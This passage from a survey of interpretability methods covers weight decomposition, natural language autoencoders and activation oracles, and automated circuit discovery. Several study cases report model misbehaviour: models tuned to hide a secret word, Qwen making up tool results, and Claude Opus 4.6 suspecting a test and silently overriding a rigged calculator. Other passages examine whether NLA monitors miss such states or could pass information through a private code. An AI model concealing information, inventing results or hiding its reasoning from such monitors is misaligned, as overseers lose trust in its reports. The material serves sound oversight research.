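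VPD's clearest advantage is that the number of units it uses hardly depends on how many are available. It always used about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents, counting those active at least once per million tokens, when given between half and four times the usual number. Transcoders used nearly all their features, whatever the dictionary size. The masks explain the difference. If VPD replaced one mechanism with three copies, each important on a different kind of text, the adversarial optimiser could triple the output on any of these texts by also turning on the two unimportant copies. A pipeline that used VPD would therefore be less likely to use its budget describing arbitrary subdivisions of the same mechanism.

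The researchers also looked for splitting by comparing directions between dictionaries. In a small transcoder, 57% of features had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents when a small VPD run was matched to a large one. This is weaker evidence against splitting than it looks, because subcomponents from different VPD runs tend not to match closely. When only the random seed changed, the average similarity between a direction and its best match in another run was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with about 0.13 for untrained subcomponents and 0.81 for ordinary single-layer transcoders. So although the number of units is stable, labels from one VPD run may not apply to the next. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many different decompositions could be equally faithful to the model.

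### Attention spread over several heads

Researchers have had trouble extending transcoders to attention, so circuits often use learned features for the MLP blocks and whole heads for attention. VPD treats every weight matrix the same way, and its attention subcomponents usually span several heads.

An attention head decides where to look by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each token it can draw on. VPD splits the query and key matrices into subcomponents, so a head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs. Ignoring an adjustment for distance, each pair contributes

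(v_q · x) × (u_q · u_k) × (v_k · x′),

where x is the vector at the current token, x′ is the vector at the other token, and the middle term uses only the entries of u that belong to that head. If the three terms are 2, 0.5 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score. The second layer has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, so there are only 720 pairs to search.

One of the six heads in this layer would usually be called a "previous token head", since it gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. But other heads also attend to that token. VPD isolated one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important at more than 96% of tokens, that interact strongly at short distances in several heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while ablating any other query subcomponent had no visible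 effect. A pipeline that used heads as its units would have had to discover that several of them share this function.

Another query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It activates strongly on the "is" in both "it is" and "she is", but it is usually important only in "it is", because it pairs with key subcomponents that respond to words such as "it" and "there". After "she", the activations of those key subcomponents are near zero, so the pairs add almost nothing to the attention score. An explainer given only activations would label the query subcomponent "linking verbs" and miss this condition. The mechanism is crude and sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

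### Small circuits and a hand edit

Adversarial masks also change which circuits look convincing. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that produced "her" with everything else removed, and found one with only six members. This circuit raised the probability to 0.895 and was easy to understand, with one path carrying gender from "princess" and another recognising the verb. But when adversarial masks partly restored other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 under those masks. The six-member circuit can produce the word, but it leaves out most of what the model does to arrive at it, including how it suppresses other answers. The researchers suspect that many published circuits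 have this problem.

A rank-one subcomponent is also easy to edit, since changing u changes what it writes without changing when it responds. The researchers found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely to the same character elsewhere. They replaced one subcomponent's write direction with the direction that promotes the token "o", and the edited model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

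They compared this edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit on text near the emoticons, but more in the rest of the dataset. With 947, it had fewer in both. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them. The edit shows that they understood what the subcomponent does, but LoRA is the better tool when there are enough examples.

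### Cost, settings and grouping

This decomposition took 400,000 training steps on about 13 billion tokens, 26 times as many as each transcoder used. Each step also requires several passes through the model to update the adversarial masks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the decomposed model is 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the Gemma 2 models, which already have public feature dictionaries, and deployed models are larger still.

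VPD also needs tuning for each new model, which usually means adjusting six settings. Two learning rates and the strength of the importance term need extensive adjustment. If the importance term is too strong, the decomposition collapses and reproduces the model badly, and if it is too weak, too many subcomponents are active at once. An automated pipeline would have to search over these settings, and each attempt would require a full training run.

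Grouping is another open problem. A subcomponent belongs to one matrix, but a mechanism may need several matrices, so Bushnaq and colleagues also developed a way to merge subcomponents into larger components. For a proposed set of k groups, the cost is

cost = Σ sᵢ(log₂k + α × rankᵢ),

where sᵢ is the number of tokens at which group i is important and rankᵢ is the number of subcomponents in it. Fewer groups are quicker to refer to, but a large group takes longer to describe each time the model uses it, and α sets the balance. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, two equally common subcomponents would merge if each were important in 90% of the cases where the other was, but not if the figure were 50%. The researchers did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups. The method also considers only subcomponents that are important at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism whose query and key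 act at different tokens.

### Decomposing only what is needed

A pipeline with a narrow purpose may not need to decompose the whole model. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen inputs. On those inputs, the subcomponents must reproduce the model's output while adversarial masks remove the remainder of the weights. On all other text, the remainder stays fully on, so it can hold every mechanism that the chosen inputs don't use.

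They used this method to extract the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. The extraction took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made from these alone behaved much like the original on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) but matched it poorly on other languages (at least 2).

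They then applied the method to a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, using just two prompts. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the standard Python abbreviations. The method found 248 subcomponents, and ablating the ones specific to a prompt erased that prompt's completion with almost no effect on other text. When they swapped the write directions within two pairs of subcomponents, the model imported numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np". This is strong evidence for the subcomponents, because training never optimised for sensible results after a swap. But memorised phrases are an easy case. If the model has redundant mechanisms for a task, the method may also find only some of them and leave the rest in the remainder.

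### A test on larger models

The most serious independent criticism comes from Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three larger models and compared it with their own method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD). The table gives scores on the intruder test, where guessing scores 20%. It also gives a ratio for how precisely they could change a chosen feature of the activations by removing components, where 1 is no better than removing random components.

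| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder test, VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| Intruder test, ASPD | 68% | 62% | 57% |
| Precision of edits, VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Precision of edits, ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |

On the two larger models, VPD's components were about as coherent as random groups of text. Ignoring low causal importances, which had helped in the original experiments, did not fix this. Cao and colleagues attribute the problem to the training signal, which has to travel back from the final output through every later layer. ASPD instead trains its components to reproduce the matrix's own output. But adding that objective to VPD raised its intruder scores only slightly.

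These results shouldn't settle the matter, because the researchers were testing a rival to their own method. They trained each decomposition on 2 billion tokens, compared with 13 billion in the original work, and VPD is sensitive to its settings and may have needed different ones. Even so, a method that needs expert tuning is not much more useful for an automated pipeline than one that doesn't work at scale.

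ASPD also loses much of what made weights attractive as a unit. Its components have to reproduce the matrix's output on real text, but they don't have to add up to the matrix or be removable in any combination. Each one switches on and off with a sparse feature of the activations, and Cao and colleagues show that an ordinary transcoder is a special case of their framework. ASPD may therefore have the same problems as learned dictionaries, including splitting and absorption. Its decomposition of all 72 weight matrices in GPT-2 small has 442,368 components, more than ten times the number of neurons in the model's MLP blocks.

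## Translating whole activations into text without choosing a smaller unit

A pipeline that uses neurons, learned features or weight components has a long list of parts to describe and test. Another group of methods avoids this by giving a language model a whole activation vector and having it describe in words what the vector contains. These methods are the main challenge to the idea that automation needs a fine unit of analysis, because nobody has to train a dictionary or label millions of features.

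### Inserting an activation into another prompt

The simplest version needs no training. In *Patchscopes*, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) run a model on a source prompt and save the activation vector at one layer and token position. They then run the model on a second prompt with a placeholder, such as the X in "Tell me facts about X". At a chosen layer, they replace the placeholder's vector with the saved one and let the model continue. The second prompt doesn't contain the source text, so anything in the output that is specific to that text has to come from the saved vector.

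Vectors from successive layers at the last token of "Alexander the Great" produced text about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander. The method clearly beat trained probes on six of twelve kinds of factual and commonsense questions and did about as well on five others.

The model reading the vector can add facts it learned in training. If the vector only identifies Alexander, later layers can add that he was king of Macedon, whether or not the source layer encoded that fact. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The output also depends on the second prompt. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) describes a test in which a small Qwen model, asked to name a document's topic, replied that the document was empty. A prompt that introduced a scientific abstract worked better, but 100 of 500 outputs still collapsed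 into repetition.

### Training a model to answer questions about activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tune the translator instead. They put an instruction in front of a message (to talk like a pirate, for instance) and have GPT write questions and answers about the instruction. They then insert the target model's activations into a copy of the model and train the copy to answer the questions. The training signal is the usual one for language models:

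loss = −Σ log p(next answer token | activations, question, answer so far).

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained translators on a wider mixture of tasks. They combined Pan and colleagues' questions with yes-or-no questions about texts and a task that needs no labels, which is to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the place where the activations came from. To insert an activation v, they add it to the placeholder's own vector h at matching length:

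h′ = h + |h| × v/|v|.

Training used about a million examples and took only 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Karvonen and colleagues' tests included 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Although the oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model, it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. They warn that oracles often give a guess when they should indicate uncertainty.

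### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Question-and-answer training works only where researchers already know the answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for known answers by scoring a description on how well a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives the activation h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, converts those paragraphs into a vector ĥ. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error |h − ĥ|², while ordinary regression trains the reconstructor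 to reduce the same error. The fraction of variance explained (FVE), also used for sparse autoencoders, measures success. It is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation exactly.

Untrained copies write nonsense because they have never been given an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on Claude's summaries of the source texts, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

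The descriptions can include things nobody thought to ask about. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When that language was Russian, the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. With an oracle, the researchers would have needed to think of asking about the user's native language.

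### The unit that remains

These methods still have a unit of analysis, usually one vector at one layer and token position, and the choice of layer can affect the results. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an NLA only on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and tested it on models with secret words. For six of the words, it did better when they gave it activations from an earlier layer. A version that reads 28 layers at once found these words more often.

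The best number of positions to average over also depends on the question. The secret word showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply, so averaging the activations over neighbouring positions diluted it. Bazzani and Mossing also gave Qwen office tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where Qwen made up a result. Averaging helped in these cases until the window grew longer than the invented passage. Anyone building a pipeline that translates whole activations therefore has to choose a unit size, much as they would have to choose a dictionary size for a sparse autoencoder.

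Translating a whole activation into text still divides it into concepts, but the division now depends on the translator's vocabulary and training data. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that a sparse autoencoder can express only combinations of its learned directions, while free text has no such fixed inventory. But the translator still has to learn what is worth mentioning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude for the four or five features of each text that would matter most for predicting what came next. The style of those summaries persisted through the later training, and the researchers accept that the summaries introduce unknown biases. With oracles, the division also depends partly on the user's question. Simple rewordings of the question changed the scores of the researchers' own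 oracles by about 10% in either direction.

There is good evidence that the descriptions follow the directions within a vector. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added and subtracted activations, as in "king − man + woman", and had NLAs for four open models describe the results. At the position of the word itself, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the word that completes the analogy ("queen"), and almost none named the subtracted word. The NLA might have produced "queen" by association from "woman" alone, so they also tested analogies where the added word's own activation never produced the answer. The combined vector still produced it 77% to 82% of the time.

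### Repeating what the prompt reveals

A description of an activation can be correct and still reveal nothing about the target model beyond the text it read. The basic control is to give a model the same text and question without any activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applied this control to six kinds of fact that earlier studies had used as tests, such as a country's currency. A Llama 3.1 translator trained on LatentQA data averaged 64% accuracy, and so did plain Llama with only the text. Patchscopes averaged 38%, even though an answer counted as correct if inserting the activation vector at any layer produced it.

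They also trained a model to recover the original prompt from the activations. When the activations came from every position, Llama answered from the recovered prompt about as accurately as the translator did. The translator could therefore have passed these tests by recovering the prompt and answering from its own knowledge.

A stricter control uses facts that only the target model was trained on. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on biographies of imaginary people. They then gave it a person's name and used a translator that had not been trained on the biographies to describe its activations. The table shows how often the answer for country of origin was right.

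| Biographies the target model learned | Trained translator | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that suit the names | 72% | 36% |
| The same countries, shuffled among the names | 3% | 2% |
| Made-up people and countries | 0% | 0% |

The translator reached 72% mostly by guessing from the names. With shuffled biographies, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the target model had learned. Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the translator on made-up biographies that the target model had never seen. The translator then gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time, although the target model had no knowledge of it.

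Oracles do somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues tested theirs on shuffled biographies they had made themselves. Their open-weight oracles reached about 14%, compared with 5% without training, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Oracles can evidently recover some facts that exist only in the target's weights, but not reliably.

The strength of the text-only model matters too. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essayist's native language. Qwen was nearly always more accurate with NLA descriptions than with the text itself, which suggests that the activations held information it couldn't state. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The verbaliser might also have inferred the answers from other content in the activation, so the result doesn't prove that Qwen had already inferred them.

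### Inventing details

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the target model's input text. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at neighbouring positions. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

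Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training signal permits false descriptions. Good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the description is true. Naming the wrong chronicle could still help the reconstructor, because it points to Korean history.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether one released NLA's reconstructor could distinguish an activation's own description from unrelated or altered ones. The reconstructor ranked the activation's own description above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked the original above a fluent rival with one falsified claim only 60.2% of the time, which is compatible with guessing, given that there were 35 such comparisons. The test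 assumes that the NLA's own description is true, so some comparisons may have set one false claim against another, which would pull the result towards 50%. Still, an FVE of 0.7 clearly doesn't show that any single sentence in a description is true.

A high FVE can also come from copying the source text. Bazzani and Mossing trained a variant that reads 12 neighbouring positions, and its descriptions contained long quotations from the source text. A reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the variant's descriptions. Their other tests showed no sign that copying was yet a serious problem. However, they found that late in training, descriptions became less informative about mathematical reasoning and historical period while the reconstruction score kept rising.

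The two parts could also score well by using a private code. One way to test for this is to paraphrase the description and see whether the reconstructor can still use it. Both Denamganaï and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing did little harm, so the descriptions seem to carry information mostly through the ordinary meaning of their words. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes a related check for a method that ranks candidate phrases, which is to swap the activation, keep the candidates fixed and see whether the ranking changes. An automated pipeline could run the same check on any translator, since an answer that stays the same after the swap didn't come from the activation.

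Bazzani and Mossing trained for accuracy directly by having Claude reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague and hedged, but doing it only for a short final phase made the claims much more accurate and only slightly vaguer. However, Claude could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation, so claims about the model's inner state, which matter most to someone looking for deception, were neither rewarded nor penalised.

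### What a translation leaves out

A translator doesn't list what a model represents, so there are no items to count or check one by one. If a description omits a concept, that is also only weak evidence that the activation doesn't represent it. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, and the NLA detected this suspicion less often than the model stated it. The researchers sampled only 50 positions from replies of several thousand tokens, but even descriptions from positions right next to the written remark did not mention the suspicion.

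Reading every position would take a lot of computation, because an NLA writes about 500 tokens per activation. A transcript of 10,000 tokens would produce 5 million tokens of description for a single layer. With a dictionary of features, a pipeline labels each feature once and can then apply the label to any text. However, Blasi Núñez and colleagues could reuse NLAs on lightly fine-tuned versions of a model without retraining the NLAs, and quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model.

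The more basic limitation is that a description of an activation doesn't explain what produced it or what the model will do with it. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with multiple-choice questions that contained a misleading hint. An NLA described the activation at the hint, and a judge decided from the description whether the hint had caused Qwen's wrong answer. Scores stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the changes to the NLA helped. They suspect that a single activation holds little information about what the model would have done under a different prompt.

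Researchers can still intervene through the text. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to say "mouse", converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. In another experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and it worked better than adding a random vector. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but not that the original state was a belief about rewards. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may be responding to it as it would to a new instruction.

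To explain a mechanism, the researchers went back to smaller units. They gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that it had computed the answer before calling the tool and then used its own result. To check this, the researchers traced how sparse autoencoder features influenced the answer. A feature for "ends with 91" was already active on the original problem, and the model's earlier answer influenced its final one more strongly than the tool's result did.

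## Assembling units into circuits automatically

To explain how a network performs a task, researchers need a circuit as well as descriptions of individual units. A circuit shows which units take part in the task and how they affect one another. Sharkey and colleagues divide the usual procedure for finding one into five steps.

1. Choose a task that the model can do and collect prompts for it.
2. Divide the network into a graph. The nodes are units, such as attention heads, MLP blocks or learned features, and the edges are the connections that carry one node's output to another.
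3. Find the nodes and edges that matter for the task, usually by patching.
4. Explain what each of those parts does, by forming hypotheses and testing them.
5. Test the circuit as a whole.

Most automatic circuit discovery covers only step 3. Software can also do much of step 5, which is mostly computing scores, but people usually choose the task and the nodes. In early 2025, step 4 still depended on researchers' intuition and custom experiments. Since then, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) have used language-model agents to explain the parts of a given circuit, in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*

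### Removing connections one at a time

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated step 3 with an algorithm called ACDC. Each attention head or MLP block can read what any earlier one added to the residual stream, so even GPT-2 small has about 32,000 of these connections, or edges. ACDC decides which edges to keep as follows.

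1. Start with the whole graph. Run the model on corrupted prompts, which don't call for the behaviour, and save every activation.
2. Go to the output node and pick one of the edges that enter it.
3. Patch that edge, so that the receiving node gets the sender's activation from the corrupted prompt.
4. Compare the predictions with the original model's. If the patch increases the KL divergence by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
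5. After testing every edge into that node, move back to the previous node, and continue until reaching the input.

ACDC measures each increase in divergence against the graph as pruned so far, so small increases can add up. With τ = 0.01, a hundred removals that each raise the divergence by 0.009 would raise it by 0.9 in total, and ACDC would accept all of them.

One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The edges covered all five types of component in the circuit those researchers had described. This shows that ACDC can reproduce careful human work, though Conmy and colleagues warn that the human circuits probably contain mistakes too.

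ACDC was less reliable on other tasks. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, it did poorly when it replaced activations with corrupted ones but recovered the circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros. On sentences where GPT-2 has to choose the right name, it missed the "negative" heads, which lower the score of the right answer, unless the threshold was very small. It missed them because removing such a head looks like an improvement when the measure is the logit gap.

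The choice of nodes largely determines whether ACDC is fast enough to be practical, because testing each edge takes one patched pass per prompt. At 1,000 passes a second and 100 prompts, testing 32,000 edges takes about 53 minutes. If the nodes were MLP neurons, GPT-2 small would have about 623 million edges between neurons in different layers, and the same test would take about two years.

### Scoring every connection at once

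Attribution patching removes this obstacle, because a few passes are enough to estimate every effect from gradients. For an edge from node u to node v, the score is

score = (u's output on the corrupted prompt − u's output on the actual prompt) · (gradient of the output measure at v's input).

If u's output changes by (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5.

The estimate assumes that the network responds linearly, and integrated gradients can reduce the resulting error. Even with integrated gradients, though, gradient methods score each edge with the rest of the network intact, so they can mispredict the effect of removing thousands of edges together. ACDC instead tests each edge after many others have already been removed.

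In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) put 13 discovery algorithms behind one interface, called CircuitKIT. They have tested six of these, which use four approaches, on four families of models, and the other seven only on the name-choosing task in GPT-2.

| Approach | How it selects parts | Main drawback | Needs corrupted prompts |
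|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient scoring (three versions) | Ranks edges by estimated effect | Linear approximation | Yes |
| ACDC | Removes edges while the output stays close | One pass per edge and prompt | Yes |
| IBCircuit | Learns a mask that keeps performance with few parts | A training run for each task | No |
| CD-T | Splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts and follows both forward | Approximations for some architectures | No |

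Having to write a suitable corrupted prompt for every example is a practical obstacle. CircuitKIT can generate these prompts from a user's dataset with a template, which automates part of step 1. A shared interface also lets researchers check whether two methods find the same circuit, which was laborious when each method had its own code and file format.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

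Researchers usually judge a circuit by three criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. The circuit should reproduce the behaviour by itself, the rest of the network should fail without it, and it should have no unnecessary parts. Arora and colleagues also used faithfulness and completeness to judge neuron circuits.

These criteria can conflict, as in a small example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). An input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Ablation sets a node to 0.

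| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | No, because B still gives the right output | Yes |
| B alone | Yes | No, because A still gives the right output | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | No, because either could go |

ACDC would remove whichever node it tested first and keep the other, so the order of testing would determine which node stayed in the circuit. A method that scores nodes separately could miss both, as it could with the backup heads in real models.

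The MIB benchmark combines faithfulness and minimality in one number. Mueller and colleagues take circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness f against the share of edges k. The circuit–model distance is the area between this curve and a perfect score of 1:

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk.

If f is 0 for circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges and 1 for larger ones, the CMD is 0.1. Lower is better, and performing either better or worse than the full model raises a circuit's CMD. The next table compares circuits made of edges with circuits made of whole nodes, both built from integrated gradients scores.

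| Task and model | Edges | Whole nodes | Random edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name, GPT-2 small | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Choosing the right name, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Easy science questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

On the science questions, whole nodes did little better than random edges. Part of the gap comes from how MIB measures size, since it counts including a node as including every edge that leaves it. But the gap also reflects a real difference, because a head that sends useful information to one later block may send irrelevant information to twenty others. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) also reports that a very small circuit sometimes needs finer nodes to be faithful, as on the name-choosing task.

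A low CMD doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right edges. Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check each method's ranking of edges against it. A perfect ranking would score 1 and an uninformative one about 0.5. The best gradient method scored 0.81, while exact patching, which had done very well by CMD on GPT-2, scored only 0.28. This test used one artificial model, and exact patching again ran on fewer examples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports that combining several methods and discarding parts with unstable effects worked particularly well in a later competition based on MIB.

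### Circuits made of sparse features

Heads and MLP blocks make small graphs, but each one does many things, so a faithful circuit made of them can still be hard to explain. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used learned features as the nodes instead. They trained sparse autoencoders for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many features as each vector has entries. An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation exactly, so they kept what was left over as an extra node:

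activation = sum of (feature activation × feature direction) + constant + error.

With the reconstruction error included, the model behaves exactly as before. The method uses gradients to estimate the effect of every feature and error node, keeps those above a threshold, and then does the same for the edges. A single gradient underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so the method averages gradients over ten steps.

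The method was tested on subject–verb agreement, including sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's ability to make the verb agree, while eliminating it with neurons required ablating hundreds. By these results, feature circuits were smaller than neuron circuits for the same faithfulness, and also more complete.

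The comparison favored features in two ways. First, an error node is an entire vector, which can contain anything the autoencoder missed, and removing the residual stream's error nodes severely reduced faithfulness. Second, the "neurons" were entries of output vectors rather than true neuron activations. When Arora and colleagues used true neuron activations and better attribution, feature circuits were no longer smaller.

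Features did have an advantage when a person had to read the circuit. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. On balanced data, it identified the profession correctly only 62% of the time, and its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time. One of the classifier's circuits contained 67 features, and they judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, many because they responded to gender. Ablating those 55 raised accuracy on the profession to 88.5% and cut the match with gender to 54%. After more training on the same biased data, accuracy reached 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers gave up on using neurons this way because they could interpret almost none of them.

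The readable circuits were far from full explanations, though. A high threshold kept the agreement circuit small enough to annotate, at 86 nodes, but its faithfulness was only 0.21, which leaves about four-fifths of the measured behaviour unexplained. The mechanism it shows is plausible. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry that information past the clause between the subject and the verb.

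Marks and colleagues then removed the need for a person to choose the task. Their software represented passages of ordinary text as vectors derived from Pythia's activations or gradients, and grouped passages with similar vectors. Each group served as a task, with the model's loss on the actual next token as the output measure. There were no corrupted prompts, so the software estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. It produced thousands of circuits for behaviours that nobody had specified.

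Some of these circuits revealed more than the groups themselves did. In one group, Pythia continues numbered sequences, for instance by predicting "4" after a second "A" in text that earlier contained "A3". Its circuit combines features that find and copy the earlier number with a feature that moves on to the next one. The circuit for another group, which looks like the single behaviour of predicting "to", contains two mechanisms, one for words that take an infinitive and one for the objects of verbs and prepositions.

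Marks and colleagues call this pipeline nearly fully automated, which is fair for the first three steps. They published the thousands of circuits without labels and describe evaluating them as an open problem. An explainer could label the features, but a label such as "the word 'to'" doesn't explain what a feature contributes to a particular circuit. The pipeline also needs good autoencoders for every layer, and training these was the main obstacle to using larger models.

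### Attribution graphs and the errors of a substitute

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traces the model's answer to one prompt at a time instead of explaining a whole task. Its nodes are features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Together, the features replace all the MLP blocks.

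The substitute is not very accurate when it runs alone. The largest one for an 18-layer model, with 10 million features, chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts (these excluded prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident). For tracing, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing error at each layer and freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their actual values. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the model's output, and the influence of one feature on another is

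edge = earlier feature's activation × total weight of the direct paths to the later feature.

The edges into a feature add up to its input, so software can compute the whole graph without anyone choosing a task or writing a corrupted prompt.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each leads to features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then to features that promote "DAG". Even short prompts can produce millions of edges, so the software prunes the graph, typically removing 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. People have still had to group similar features and name the groups, although *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate much of this work.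 Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making the graphs from open-weight models.

The substitute's errors limit what a graph can explain. An error node has no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's words and the other 39% to error nodes. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the words. As *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out, the correction also applies only to a single input, so the same substitute isn't guaranteed to match the model on other text.

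The substitute may match the original model's output but compute it differently. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in the substitute and making the same changes in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew with every layer. The graph's predictions of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. The graphs are therefore a good source of hypotheses, but researchers still need to test each important edge by intervening on the original model.

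A substitute can also make a mechanism look simpler than it is. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path through seven successive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version replaced these with features in the first layer. This made the graph easier to read but hid a loop in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other. If the real model contains that loop, the shorter graph is wrong.

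Freezing attention also leaves out the mechanism that determines where heads attend. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to what followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph would show that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction, but not why the head attended to it.

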